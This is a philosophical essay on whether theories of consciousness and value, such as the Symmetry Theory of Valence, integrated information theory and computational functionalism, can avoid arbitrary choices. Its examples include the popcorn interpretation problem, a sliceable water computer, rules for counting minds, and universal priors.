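A reader of Johnson's essay found the theory wildly implausible and joked that a square should be happier than a rectangle. The reader added that other people had claimed nearly the opposite, that goodness is complexity. Johnson replied that the reader hadn't studied the theory and would do better to ask what it predicts.

Since nobody can calculate the mathematical object for a real brain, Johnson assumes that symmetrical brain activity goes with a symmetrical object. He also assumes that the symmetry appears at nearly every scale, so that rough measurements of part of the brain will be enough. He then proposes three tests:

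- **Compressing brain activity.** Among brain states that are equally conscious, the more pleasant ones should be more compressible.
- **Stimulating the brain magnetically.** Gentle pulses to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, should feel better at harmonious frequencies, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 cycles per second, than at slightly different ones, such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02.
- **Stimulating the vagus nerve.** Harmonious music should feel best when electrical pulses to this nerve are in time with it, less good when the pulses follow different music, and worse still when they are dissonant.

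Johnson couldn't afford the magnetic test. In 2017, his colleague Andrés Gómez-Emilsson described a way to estimate valence from brain scans by breaking brain activity down into harmonics, but Johnson wrote that year that they didn't yet know whether their predictions were right. QRI planned to begin testing the theory in 2021. Johnson published a shorter version of his case in 2023, after leaving QRI. The website Closer to Truth quotes Gómez-Emilsson in 2024 describing the theory as a "potential framework" for understanding why some deep meditative states affect people's wellbeing. None of this is a completed test by QRI or an independent laboratory, and QRI's summary lists the three proposals without results.

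A successful test would also be hard to interpret. A commenter on the extract suggested that symmetry might often cause pleasure without being what pleasure is. If people enjoyed the synchronised pulses most, the result would fit either explanation. A failure would be ambiguous too, because a supporter could keep the theory and blame the assumption that symmetrical music produces a symmetrical mathematical object. Applications of the theory usually make this assumption, according to QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*. Taylor, in *a review of principia qualia*, objects that Johnson is moving too fast, because we can learn little from correlations between symmetry and pleasure without a broader theory of consciousness.

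### Contrived interpretations of C-fibres

C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers often use "pain is C-fibres firing" as an example of a physical theory of pain. Tomasik argues that higher-level physical kinds such as C-fibres allow contrived interpretations too. The basic laws of physics describe particles and fields, not C-fibres, so someone has to decide which arrangements of particles count as C-fibres. If a bag of popcorn can be contrivedly interpreted as a tortured mind, it can also be interpreted as containing a C-fibre, with some kernels standing for the fibre's outer membrane and others for the charged atoms that pass through it.

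Tomasik thinks that definitions strict enough to exclude contrived cases will also exclude too many minds. We could define C-fibres by their chemistry, which would exclude popcorn kernels because they aren't charged atoms, even if someone says they represent them. But if we list the exact molecules in Ana's C-fibres, we exclude Ben's. If we require only the same kinds of molecules, we include Ben but exclude a Martian with a different chemistry and a patient whose neurons surgeons have replaced with silicon chips. To include them, we would have to define a C-fibre by what it does, which brings us back to functionalism.

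Someone who thinks that only animals like us can feel pain could accept the chemical definition. Tomasik's argument is more of a problem for people who want their theory to cover aliens and machines. Johnson does, so he looks for a property more basic than C-fibres that many kinds of matter could have. But he still has to say which physical processes in a brain determine the mathematical object, at what scale to describe them, and where the conscious system ends. According to QRI, scale and boundaries are among the eight problems he thinks a theory of consciousness has to solve. Until he solves them, the woman watching the river is as much a puzzle for him as for a functionalist.

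### Which physical quantity matters?

Some physical quantities depend on the frame of reference. A moving ball, for example, has no kinetic energy from the point of view of someone moving alongside it. There are also many frame-invariant quantities, such as electric charge, that hardly anyone thinks matter morally. Anyone who defines value in physical terms therefore has to explain why their chosen quantity is the right one.

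Tomasik says that symmetry is at most a small part of what he looks for when he decides how much a system matters. He cares mainly about what cognitive scientists study, such as learning, preferences and introspection. He would treat how much a system integrates information as one interesting measure among a thousand others, including its number of neurons and the energy it uses.

Johnson can answer that he is proposing a theory of what pleasantness is, not choosing what to care about. On his theory, pleasantness consists in symmetry, much as the heat of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, and evidence could show that he is wrong. This is a good answer if there is a fact about which systems feel pleasure, but Tomasik denies that there is one. Even if Johnson is right about pleasure, he needs a further argument to show that nothing else has value. Someone could accept the Symmetry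 Theory of Valence as an account of pleasure, one item on Frankena's list, and still agree with Yudkowsky that repeating the single best experience forever would be terrible.

### The many values of Φ

Integrated information theory, which is more developed than Johnson's theory, measures consciousness with a quantity called Φ. QRI says that Johnson admires the theory's goal of finding a mathematical object for each experience, even if its formula is wrong. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, point out that if Φ is the amount of consciousness in a system, it should always be well-defined, and no other formula should fit the theory's axioms equally well. They describe three ways Φ fails to meet these standards.

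*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker 2023, first posted in 2021) shows how large the problem can be in version 3.0 of the theory. The theory starts with a network of parts and the rules for how its state changes. For each group of one or more parts, it identifies the set of parts whose past the group gives the most information about, in a sense the theory defines, and does the same for the future. These sets determine probability distributions used to calculate Φ. Often several sets tie for most informative, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them, although different choices can lead to different values of Φ.

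The standard software, PyPhi, breaks ties by choosing the largest set or, if the largest sets are the same size, the first one it considers. Hanson and Walker wrote a version that follows every tied option. They illustrate the problem with an AND gate and an OR gate that feed into each other. In a simplified calculation, one choice gives (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36, and an equally permitted choice gives half that, (1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72.

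They then did the full calculation for ten small systems with published values of Φ. These four show the range of results:

| System | Published Φ | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| An AND gate and an OR gate | 0.09 | 83 values, including 0 |
| Three parts of the network that controls cell division in yeast | 0.09 | 244 values, from 0 to 0.83 |
| Four AND gates | 0.11 | Several, including 0 |
| A simple light detector | 1 | Only 1 |

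Only the light detector had a single permitted value. The other three systems in the table could have either zero or positive values, so the theory doesn't determine whether they are conscious at all.

Other researchers had already proposed ways to deal with ties, but Hanson and Walker find problems with each. Choosing the largest or smallest set doesn't always help, because tied sets can be the same size. Two other proposals give a Φ of zero to some systems that clearly integrate information.

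Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common in larger systems, which would make the problem worse for a human brain. This argument is less convincing, because they undercount the possible probability distributions. Their formula gives at most 16 ways to divide four equal units of probability among four states, but there are 35. How common ties are in a brain is still an open question.

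The study shows that a theory can look mathematically precise and still leave important choices open. Some of these choices come before the calculation, since someone has to decide which physical things count as the parts of the network. Johnson makes a similar complaint about the theory in his book. The study doesn't refute the idea that consciousness is physical, or even that it has an exact measure, and a later version of the theory could include a better rule for ties.

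Other choices concern the formula itself. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the theory measure the difference between probability distributions in different ways. Hanson and Walker doubt that reflecting on what it is like to be conscious could show which is correct, and recommend using experiments to rule out formulas that make false predictions. Experiments on people could rule out many formulas, but two that gave the same results for every human brain might still give different results for an insect or a computer.

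## Whether conditions on valid computation are easier to accept than rules for counting minds

None of these theories avoids arbitrary choices, but some arbitrary choices may be easier to accept than others. Taylor could accept having no simple rule for whether a bag of popcorn runs a mind, because she already thought human value was complex. Someone who agrees with her about popcorn might still be reluctant to accept an arbitrary rule for how many minds an object runs, because under such a rule, sliding a thin sheet into a machine can double the amount of suffering.

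### A computer made of water

In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) describe a computer that runs on water instead of electricity. A stream in a pipe stands for 1, and a dry pipe stands for 0. In the AND gate, if both inputs are running, the streams collide and the water drops into a cup that leads to the output pipe. A single stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output pipe and the drain makes the output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Combining the two designs gives a NAND gate, whose output is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and enough NAND gates can do anything an ordinary computer can. A cup that empties itself when full can serve as a clock. The computer would be enormous and would often go wrong, but it could have a mind if running the right computation is enough for having one.

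Each gate works the same way throughout its depth, so a thin sheet can divide it into a front half and a back half without blocking any stream. Pressing a button lowers a sheet into every pipe and gate at once. There are now two computers, each carrying out the whole computation with half the water. If we put food colouring in the front half, the back half stays clear. Pressing the button again lifts the sheets and merges the two computers.

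Copying a whole person in a thought experiment adds a second body, so a second mind is unsurprising. Here the amount of matter stays the same. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". They designed the computer so that nobody has to take it apart or rebuild it, because doing so might affect the mind in some other way.

Nick Bostrom's example of a brain in which an insulator divides the wires raises the same problem. The usual reply is that the brain wouldn't notice the insulator. Tomasik points out that this reply already assumes how many brains there are, since there could now be two brains, neither of which notices it. He adds that no law conserves consciousness as physical laws conserve mass and energy.

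It's tempting to believe all of the following about a water computer whose mind is in pain:

- Thicker pipes don't make the pain matter more.
- Two separate computers in pain are twice as bad as one.
- Sliding in the sheet doesn't make things any worse.

At least one of these claims must be false. If thickness doesn't matter, the undivided computer is exactly as bad as one thin computer. The sheet divides it into two thin computers, so if two are twice as bad as one, the sheet has made things twice as bad.

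### Ten hours of running

Suppose the undivided computer runs a mind in constant pain worth −1 an hour. We can leave it whole for ten hours or divide it, and we can count copies of the mind, the amount of matter that runs it, or the number of different computations:

| | Never divided | In two for the last five hours | In two throughout | In eight throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count copies | −10 | −15 | −20 | −80 |
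| Count matter | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Count different computations | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Bostrom counts copies, and integrated information theory in effect does too, because each half has the same causal structure as the undivided computer and therefore the same Φ. Under this rule, ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 thin computers and a total of −10,240. The halving can continue until the pipes get too narrow for the water to flow properly. If the mind were happy instead of in pain, buying more sheets might be the cheapest way to do good.

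Merging the halves back together looks bad under this rule if the minds are happy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a person who accepts the rule might have a duty not to reduce the number of minds, similar to the duty not to kill. They compare pressing the button to giving someone a general anaesthetic, which most people don't consider wrong in itself. The comparison isn't very close, because an anaesthetic interrupts a patient's experience, whereas the merged computer keeps running with everything both halves remembered. It's hard to say who has lost anything, so someone could count two experiences while the sheet is in and still deny that lifting it kills anyone.

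Counting matter avoids these problems, but it makes the thickness of the computer's parts morally important. Under this rule, an engineer who rebuilt the water computer with a tenth of the water would remove nine-tenths of the pain, even though the mind would beg for help just as desperately as before. We would also have to decide whether to count the water, the pipes or the energy.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are more hopeful about theories that identify consciousness with a physical field, such as the electromagnetic field in a brain. If the amount of consciousness depends on the field's energy, each half of a divided field has less of it than the whole had. A complicated field might also be impossible to slice into two working copies in any direction, which could explain why nobody can divide a brain the way the sheet divides the water computer. But if someone did divide such a system, each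 half might complain of the same pain for the same reasons, and the theory would have to explain why each complaint was only half as serious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave the details to future research.

The remaining rule counts each different computation once, however many machines run it. It has the ugly consequence that hurting someone can improve the total. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are running nearly the same computation. Alice and Bob are each in pain worth −10, and Carol is in milder pain worth −4, for a total of −24. If we made Carol's pain worse and nudged all three into exactly the same state, the total would rise to −10, because there would be only one experience.

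It doesn't stop trivial changes from affecting the total either. Suppose that, once the sheet is in, a single 0 in the back half becomes a 1, so that the halves now run slightly different computations. If this creates a second mind at once, changing one digit has added a mind, which inserting the sheet was supposed not to do. If the second mind appears only after enough digits have changed, the last of those changes adds it. If it arrives gradually, we have to explain what a third of a new mind is, and whether it belongs to the front half or the back.

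Bostrom also objects that if identical experiences count only once, relieving Ana's pain may achieve nothing. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience happens somewhere, in which case someone far away would still be having exactly the same pain.

### Between one mind and three

In another case, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a computer runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. If we count copies, ten hours of pain come to −30 instead of −10, although the engineers only wanted the machine to be reliable. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that the water computer would also need a lot of error correction, so the counting problem could arise before anyone touched the button.

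How separate the runs are depends on when the computer takes a vote. If the runs are in different rooms and the computer compares them only at the end, they seem as independent as the two halves of the divided water computer. But the computer could also take a vote after every step and send the winning result back to all three runs. Each run's next step would then depend on the other two, and the three would look more like one mind with spare parts. The computer could also vote once an hour or once a second. We can measure how much the runs affect one another, but it's hard to believe that the amount of pain depends on how often the computer takes a vote.

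Bostrom accepts that there are cases between one mind and two. He imagines a brain whose duplicate components are connected by unreliable switches, and concludes that an experience can belong to a fraction of a subject, such as 0.3. The fraction describes the amount of pain, not its intensity. Two people with identical headaches have more pain in total than one, though neither headache hurts more, and he thinks the total can also increase by less than a whole person's pain. On this view, 1.3 copies of our mind would produce −13 in ten hours.

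Counting minds in fractions removes the sudden jump from one mind to two. But we would still need a rule for why a certain amount of mixing counts as 0.3 rather than 0.4, and some people will conclude that a theory of mind that leads to fractions of a subject must contain a mistake.

Shared hardware in ordinary computers raises the same difficulty. Many processors send one instruction to several sets of circuits, which carry it out on separate data. Suppose such a processor runs the same simulated mind for two customers. Each customer's data are separate, but a single controller directs both sets of circuits at every step. The Global Priorities Institute's question about overlapping subjects applies here, since the processor could contain two subjects that overlap in the controller, or one subject whose data it stores twice.

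A mind can also have parts that matter morally themselves. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the people of China imitate a brain's neurons by passing messages to one another. Tomasik asks whether the resulting brain should count as much as one citizen, or more, and admits that he finds the question very confusing. He thinks we are trying to impose boundaries on something that has none. If he is right, there is no correct number of minds to discover, but anyone choosing between helping the brain and helping a citizen still has to compare them.

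### An argument for treating the two choices differently

Someone with Taylor's view could use these cases to argue that she can accept arbitrary details in a validity condition more easily than in a counting rule. Taylor didn't make this argument, and neither did Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, so this is a reconstruction:

1. Anyone who talks about computation, for any purpose, has to say what counts as running one.
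2. Validity conditions are short.
3. They work as a filter that we apply once. An object passes or fails, and passing doesn't multiply its value.
4. They mostly exclude things that nobody cared about, such as popcorn.
5. A counting rule can multiply the value of everything that passes, and it can let trivial physical changes alter the total.
6. So a person who already expects value to contain unexplained details can add a validity condition at little cost, while an arbitrary counting rule could change most of her conclusions.

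On this argument, the arbitrary details in validity conditions do less damage than those in rules for counting minds. That seems right for popcorn and the sheet. Hardly anyone would change their plans if popcorn turned out not to run minds, but many would if a button could create a thousand of them.

### What programmers need

A programmer who says that her laptop is running a spreadsheet needs a way to deny that her desk is running it too, because the laptop adds up her numbers and the desk doesn't. This reason for having some validity condition is independent of ethics, and it gives the argument much of its appeal.

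However, people who work with computers also count. An operating system lists how many copies of a program are running. An engineer might count the computer that takes the majority result of three runs as one reliable machine, while the company that sold the program might charge for three copies. Both counts are useful, but neither measures how much pain there is.

The same is true of validity conditions. Percy accepts that scientists can choose among descriptions of a computation based on what they want to explain, unless they want to explain consciousness. The programmer's needs therefore give us a reason to exclude the desk, but we may not be able to use them to decide the cases that a theory of minds has to cover.

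An ethicist probably also needs a counting rule. She can decide whether the water computer is in pain without one, but she probably needs one to choose between helping it and helping Ana. Tomasik's weights serve the same purpose as a filter, so even people who focus on computation can use a scale instead of a dividing line.

A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that the programmer's reason comes from outside ethics, and that the commercial habit of charging for copies gives much weaker support to a theory of suffering. I grant that, but the programmer's reason supports having some condition, and much of the disagreement is about which one.

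### Short rules with long definitions

Shortness doesn't distinguish validity conditions from counting rules, because a counting rule can be even shorter. Chalmers's main condition is that each part of the computation needs its own physical region and the rules have to hold for every combination of values. A shorter counting rule is "Count every causally separate system that runs the computation."

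Each rule contains a phrase that needs a much longer definition. The three runs show this for "causally separate" in the counting rule, and virtual memory shows it for "its own physical region" in Chalmers's rule. We can't be sure which rule would be longer once it had enough detail to cover every such case.

It is also odd for someone who thinks value is complex to praise a rule for being short, since she already accepts that the right description of value may be very long. She could say that a short rule leaves less room for clauses added to get a desired verdict. That is a good reason to distrust a counting rule with forty exceptions, but it doesn't count against a counting rule that fits in ten words.

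### A filter can let through too many minds

Applying a filter and then a multiplier assumes that we already know which objects to put through the filter. After the sheet divides the water computer, the front and back halves each pass. The two halves together may also pass, if we take the values from the front half and treat the back half as merely attached. If everything that passes counts as a mind, there are three minds and the total for ten hours is −30.

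With eight thin computers, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways to choose one or more of them, and each choice picks out a system that runs the computation. At −10 each, the total becomes −2,550. To get back to −80, we need a rule against counting the combinations, which is itself a counting rule. So the filter isn't really a separate step that we can finish before choosing how to count.

A supporter could build the rule into the condition by requiring that a system contain no spare parts. Each of the eight thin computers would then pass on its own, and the combinations would fail. But brains have spare parts too, which was Percy's objection to counting only the smallest system. Conditions on computation can therefore need the same adjustments as rules for counting, though a good rule may still exist.

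### Plugging the dry pipes

Bishop objected that the counterfactual condition makes experience depend on idle code. The same objection applies to the water computer. Suppose we know in advance which pipes will stay dry for the whole ten hours, and we plug them. Every stream flows exactly as it would have done, but the computer can no longer respond properly to many inputs that it might have received, so it no longer runs the original computation. If the simpler computation it does run isn't enough for a mind, plugging the dry pipes has changed the total from −10 to 0, whereas the sheet only doubled it.

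Percy describes a similar puzzle, based on work by the philosopher Gary Bartlett, for theories on which consciousness requires information to loop back to an earlier stage of processing. Suppose someone removes part of the loop just after a signal has passed through that part and before the signal returns to the earlier stage. The processing up to that moment is unchanged. If the removal affects the experience even before the signal would have returned, the experience depends on a part that is no longer there. If it doesn't, the theory's defenders have to explain why the loop was necessary.

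These changes look as trivial as inserting the sheet. In his silicon-chip case, Chalmers rejected sudden losses of experience because they would introduce "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote this remark as a reason to be uneasy about the sheet, but it applies equally well to the plugs.

A defender of the condition can reasonably reply that after we plug one dry pipe, the computer runs a slightly different computation, perhaps that of a mind that can't respond to the colour blue. Such a mind could be in just as much pain. The pain would disappear only after we had plugged many pipes, and it might fade gradually. But this reply moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. We still have to decide how many responses a mind can lose before it stops mattering, and we can no longer use the validity condition to decide.

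The sheet and the plugs also both change only what would happen in other circumstances. While nothing disturbs the water computer, its streams carry the same 1s and 0s with the sheet as they did without it, but the sheet would stop a fault in the front half from spreading to the back half. Anyone who thinks that unused pipes can affect a mind therefore can't dismiss the sheet as trivial just because it leaves the computation running as before. Those who think that only actual events matter have a reason to reject the counterfactual condition in its strict form.

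She could adopt the weaker dispositional condition, which would let her ignore the dry pipes. I think this is the most promising way to defend the argument, though she would still have to say which unused parts matter.

### Would anyone miss what the conditions exclude?

Few people would mind some arbitrariness in validity conditions that excluded only popcorn and walls. But conditions weak enough to be uncontroversial don't exclude everything they need to. Chalmers had to require separate parts as well, to exclude the rock with a clock and a dial. That requirement could also exclude programs in virtual memory, some of which might be minds that people care about very much.

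Percy notes that philosophers have generally not accepted even stricter definitions of computation, because some of them would exclude virtual machines, which are programs that imitate one computer on another. Programmers use virtual machines constantly, which is evidence against the definitions that exclude them. The example also shows that "minimum condition" can mean either the weakest condition that meets programmers' needs, which must allow virtual machines, or the weakest condition that excludes every unwanted mind, which may be much more demanding.

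Tomasik describes a harder case, in which a program stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body as a list of numbers and keeps updating the list. He has some trouble believing that the program would be a conscious copy of you, since it seems so unlike what goes on in a brain. But he points out that real physics also consists of tiny particles changing position, and that the same larger pattern appears in both, so he leans towards counting the program.

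Under Chalmers's condition, the verdict might depend on a technicality. Each particle has a fixed place in the list, but atoms move in and out of cells, so the entries that make up a particular neuron keep changing. Whether the neuron has "its own physical region" then depends on how we define a region. The answer affects something people care about, and a person might reasonably want to know it before agreeing to let the program replace her.

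Patterns that form by chance are a less practical example. Tomasik imagines that the wind blows some dust around so that it briefly copies the firing of neurons in a conscious brain. The dust would fail the counterfactual condition, because a slightly different breeze would have ruined the pattern. Some people would count it anyway, because it did copy the firing. Tomasik does think that whole brains that form by chance matter, though he expects them to be extremely rare. A chance brain made of real neurons might pass the condition for as long as it lasted, so we shouldn't assume that the same answer applies to both cases.

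Almost any version of the conditions will admit a pocket calculator, so excluding things that are too simple requires something more. Percy considers theories on which a system becomes conscious once it is complex enough, as water freezes once it is cold enough. He suggests that the change might happen at 10,000 or 10¹⁰ independent ways of interacting with the environment, for example, and objects that nobody has explained why it should happen at either number. A supporter of the absorption argument can reply that this is a question about which computations matter, not about which objects run them. That is correct, but it means the short list of conditions excludes much less than it first appeared to.

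If the only reason for a condition is that it excludes what nobody cares about, we have chosen it for its results and have no independent reason to accept it. The supporter should rely on the programmer's reason instead, and treat our lack of concern for popcorn as a check.

### What a complex view should refuse to absorb

A more general objection is that someone could defend any unexplained condition by saying that value is complex, even a rule that only blue sheets create new minds. This defense therefore gives no reason to accept one such condition over another.

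Taylor's attitude suggests part of an answer. She wanted to keep looking for a simple rule, and a person who thinks this way accepts an unexplained detail only until she finds something better. She can also reject the rule about blue sheets immediately, because it conflicts with the regularity condition that things differing only in trivial ways should receive similar concern.

But the regularity condition doesn't favour filters over counting rules. If inserting the sheet makes only a trivial difference, a counting rule that doubles the total breaks the condition. A strict filter also breaks it if plugging pipes that were going to stay dry anyway reduces the total to zero. We could soften both by letting the number of minds rise gradually as the halves become more independent, and letting concern fall gradually as a system loses responses it never uses. The softened rules satisfy the condition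 about equally well, but each needs an exact curve that nobody knows how to choose.

She might add that a detail is acceptable only if there is a reason to include it, even if its exact position is arbitrary. This standard would rule out blue sheets. It would allow validity conditions, because of the laptop and desk examples, but it would also allow some counting rule, because two people in pain seem worse than one. So a complex view can have standards, but standards like this one don't favour validity conditions over counting rules.

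### How much a mistake can change

I think two differences remain. One is that we have more evidence about validity than about counting. We encounter rocks, walls, laptops and brains every day, and accounts of computation that disagree about nearly everything else agree that a rock doesn't run a spreadsheet. We have much less everyday evidence about the sheet. No two people run exactly the same computation, so counting copies and counting different computations give the same answer for every human being who has ever lived. We do have some evidence against counting matter, since people's brains differ in size and hardly anyone thinks a headache matters more in a bigger brain. Otherwise, the counting rules give different answers mostly in cases that nobody has seen.

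The other difference is how much worse a small change can make the total. Plugging or unplugging dry pipes can shift the value of the undivided computer's ten hours between 0 and −10, but no lower. If we count copies, the total is limited only by how thin the pipes can be.

This matters to someone who isn't sure which rule is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that copies count and a 90% chance that only the amount of matter does. If sheets divide the computer into 1,024, her expected total is 0.1 × (−10,240) + 0.9 × (−10) = −1,033, and more than 99% of that comes from a rule she thinks is probably wrong. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that plugging the dry pipes has ended the pain, her expected total for the undivided computer is −9, close to the −10 she would have given otherwise. So a counting rule can determine nearly all of her expected total even when she doubts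 it, while a validity condition she doubts as much can leave the total almost unchanged.

The limit applies only when we know which machine we are arguing about. If she is unsure whether rocks and walls run minds, she has to consider a small chance that they run far more minds than any number of sheets could, though she may have no reason to expect those minds to be unhappy rather than happy. And if most minds are programs that move their data around in memory, an error about separate parts could affect nearly all of them.

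The limit also doesn't protect against a change that makes suffering seem to disappear. Under a rule that counts copies, the owner of 1,024 suffering computers can lift all the sheets and leave one mind in pain. He may also be able to plug the pipes he doesn't expect to use and, under a strict counterfactual condition, claim that nobody is left to help.

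## Whether arbitrary choices make a moral theory inconsistent or unable to settle disputes

Johnson thinks it is a mistake to accept that one's rule for popcorn, or for copies of a mind, is partly arbitrary and think no more about it. He argues that a theory of value based on computations contradicts itself unless each physical system has one correct interpretation, and that people who hold such a theory can't settle their disagreements about who suffers.

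### Two codes and opposite rankings

Johnson suspects that, given any computational definition of value, someone could prove that system A is better than system B and also that B is better than A. Two small machines illustrate the worry. Each stores the quality of its current feeling as a four-digit binary number. A's memory contains 1001 and B's contains 0011. Suppose that the machines' behaviour fits two codes equally well, ordinary binary and the code that many computers use for negative numbers:

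| | A (1001) | B (0011) | Which feels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 9 | 3 | A |
| Code with negative numbers | −7 | 3 | B |

"A is better than B in ordinary binary" and "B is better than A in the other code" are both true. They don't conflict, just as "it is morning in Lisbon" doesn't conflict with "it is evening in Tokyo". We would contradict ourselves only if we left out the codes and asserted both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Johnson is right that this would be a disaster, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

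Whether a moral theory is inconsistent or unable to settle disputes depends on how it combines the rankings from different interpretations. If A counts as better whenever it is better under *some* interpretation, the theory is inconsistent, because B then counts as better too. If A has to be better under *every* interpretation, neither machine counts as better, so the theory is consistent but can't settle the dispute. Choosing one code gives one ranking, and so does Tomasik's weighted average. With equal weights, A is worth (9 − 7)/2 = 1 and B is worth 3, and A comes out ahead only if ordinary binary gets more than five-eighths of the weight. The last two methods involve an arbitrary choice, but neither produces a contradiction.

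A person can still behave inconsistently if she changes codes between decisions. Suppose there is only enough power for one machine. On Monday she uses ordinary binary and pays £10 to move the power supply from B to A. On Tuesday she uses the other code and pays another £10 to move it back, so she has lost £20 and the power supply is where it started. She can avoid this by sticking to one code, even if that code isn't uniquely correct.

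### The universal prior

Taylor answered Johnson by comparing interpretations with the universal prior. The universal prior, like UDASSA, favours sequences of digits that short programs can print on a chosen reference machine. Suppose the shortest program for ten zeros on one machine is 10 digits long, and the shortest program for nine zeros followed by a 1 is 20 digits long. Considering only these two programs, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, that the next digit after nine zeros is another zero. On a machine with the two lengths swapped, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that it is a 1.

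The universal prior therefore isn't objective, but it is consistent, because each reference machine gives a single coherent set of probabilities. Taylor said a machine that expects a 1 after nine zeros looks weird, although it is hard to say exactly why without relying on another reference machine. She expected any standard under which popcorn runs a cat's brain to look weird in the same way, and didn't regard this as a fatal flaw.

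A commenter on Johnson's essay cited Scott Aaronson's suggestion that an object contributes nothing to a computation if access to it wouldn't help anyone solve the problem faster. This might explain some of the weirdness. Popcorn fails the test because it wouldn't help, just as Searle's wall wouldn't help anyone write a letter.

Taylor's comparison is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It is less reassuring about how much the arbitrary choice matters, because evidence corrects predictions but not interpretations. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences, and predictions stop depending on it as the sequence gets longer. Someone who wrongly expects a 1 after nine zeros will change her mind after seeing enough further zeros. But popcorn kernels tumble the same way whether or not we interpret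 them as running a cat's brain, so watching them longer won't show that the interpretation is wrong.

### When a bad prior guides actions

Even in AI theory, the choice of reference machine can matter much more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice affects description lengths, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

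They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. They then construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it:

1. They describe a world that looks exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect for as long as it follows the policy. After the first departure, the agent gets no reward ever again.
2. They give this world most of the probability. In one version, it gets about 99%.
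3. AIXI then expects a departure to earn less than 1% of the maximum reward, so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that.
4. Since AIXI never departs from the policy, it never finds out whether the punishment is real.

An agent rewarded for each digit it predicts correctly could keep getting only a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half right. The machine behind this prior can still be similar to an ordinary one by at least one measure. In the 99% version, Leike and Hutter estimate that it can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most seven extra digits. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to include the policy.

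Leike and Hutter note that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point, with the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An ethicist can't use this remedy for popcorn, because however many interpretations she tries, she won't receive a reward that shows which one was right.

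No one has found a reference machine that everyone has to accept, either. Choosing one that translates easily to and from some standard machine is circular, as is Leuenberger's proposal to choose the simplest one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe instead, and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This resembles Johnson's preference for frame-invariant definitions. However, we can't measure that volume until we know which physical objects compute the message, and an ethicist wanted the reference machine to help answer that question.

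Johnson replied to Taylor that the lack of a clean mapping between physics and computations could be a trivial problem or an enormous one. He thought it would be especially large for people who locate value in computations and want to decide how to shape the whole universe. If they could fill a galaxy with 10²⁰ copies of either machine A or machine B, choosing A would make the future better by 6 × 10²⁰ in ordinary binary but worse by 10 × 10²⁰ in the other code. Taylor agreed that this would be a large problem. Johnson ended by saying he didn't think they disagreed about any facts, only about what followed from them.

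### Intuition duels

Johnson's second objection is that people who deny that there is a correct definition of suffering can only pit their intuitions against one another, in what he calls "intuition duels". His example is a disagreement between Tomasik and Yudkowsky, who both think of the mind as a kind of computation. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky has said he is confident that animals aren't conscious, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson thinks that a theory that can't settle whether dogs suffer has no chance of settling whether aliens or simulated brains do. He adds that such disagreements have done little harm so far, partly because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet started making new kinds of minds that matter morally.

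The disagreement about animals is partly factual. Suppose Tomasik and Yudkowsky both thought that a chicken guards an injured leg and learns to avoid whatever hurt it, but doesn't think about its own thoughts. They could still disagree about whether it suffers, because they have different standards. But if an experiment showed that chickens do think about their own thoughts, they might meet both standards. Tomasik similarly writes on Reducing Suffering that once we have chosen a criterion for suffering, such as a certain kind of self-awareness, whether insects meet it is an open factual question.

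Another commenter on Johnson's essay replied that no theory of mind, whether functionalist, physicalist or dualist, settles these disputes by itself, and guessed that at least 70% of the work is empirical. This seems right about current theories, since two people who both believe that pain is a physical property can disagree about which property it is. But Johnson's complaint is about what would happen after the empirical work was finished. If there is a fact about which physical property pain is, someone might eventually show which of those two people is wrong. Without a fact about what suffering is, Tomasik and Yudkowsky could know everything about chickens and still disagree.

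### Tables and picnic rocks

Tomasik compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock is really a table when people eat their lunch on it. The rock has some features of a typical table and lacks others. Once we know its shape and what people do with it, there is no further fact to discover, and we only have to decide how to use the word. Max Daniel, then the executive director of the Foundational Research Institute, used the comparison in a reply to Johnson. He asked why the lack of an exact definition is a problem for the concept of suffering if it isn't one for the concept of a table.

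Johnson argued that we can care about something only to the degree that we can define it objectively. He imagined someone who says that "gnireffus" is the most terrible thing in the universe, but that there is no objective way to tell what counts as gnireffus. We would find this person hard to take seriously, but mainly because nobody has ever come across a clear case of gnireffus. Everyone knows clear cases of suffering, such as a child with a burned hand, and we can care about those without being able to define the borderline cases.

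Johnson's better reply is that vague words lose their meaning when we use them far outside their usual contexts. The word "table" is clear in a kitchen and fairly clear on a beach, but if someone asked whether a cloud of gas was a table, we wouldn't know what she meant. The institute wanted to talk about suffering in simulated brains and even video-game characters, which are very different from the child with the burned hand.

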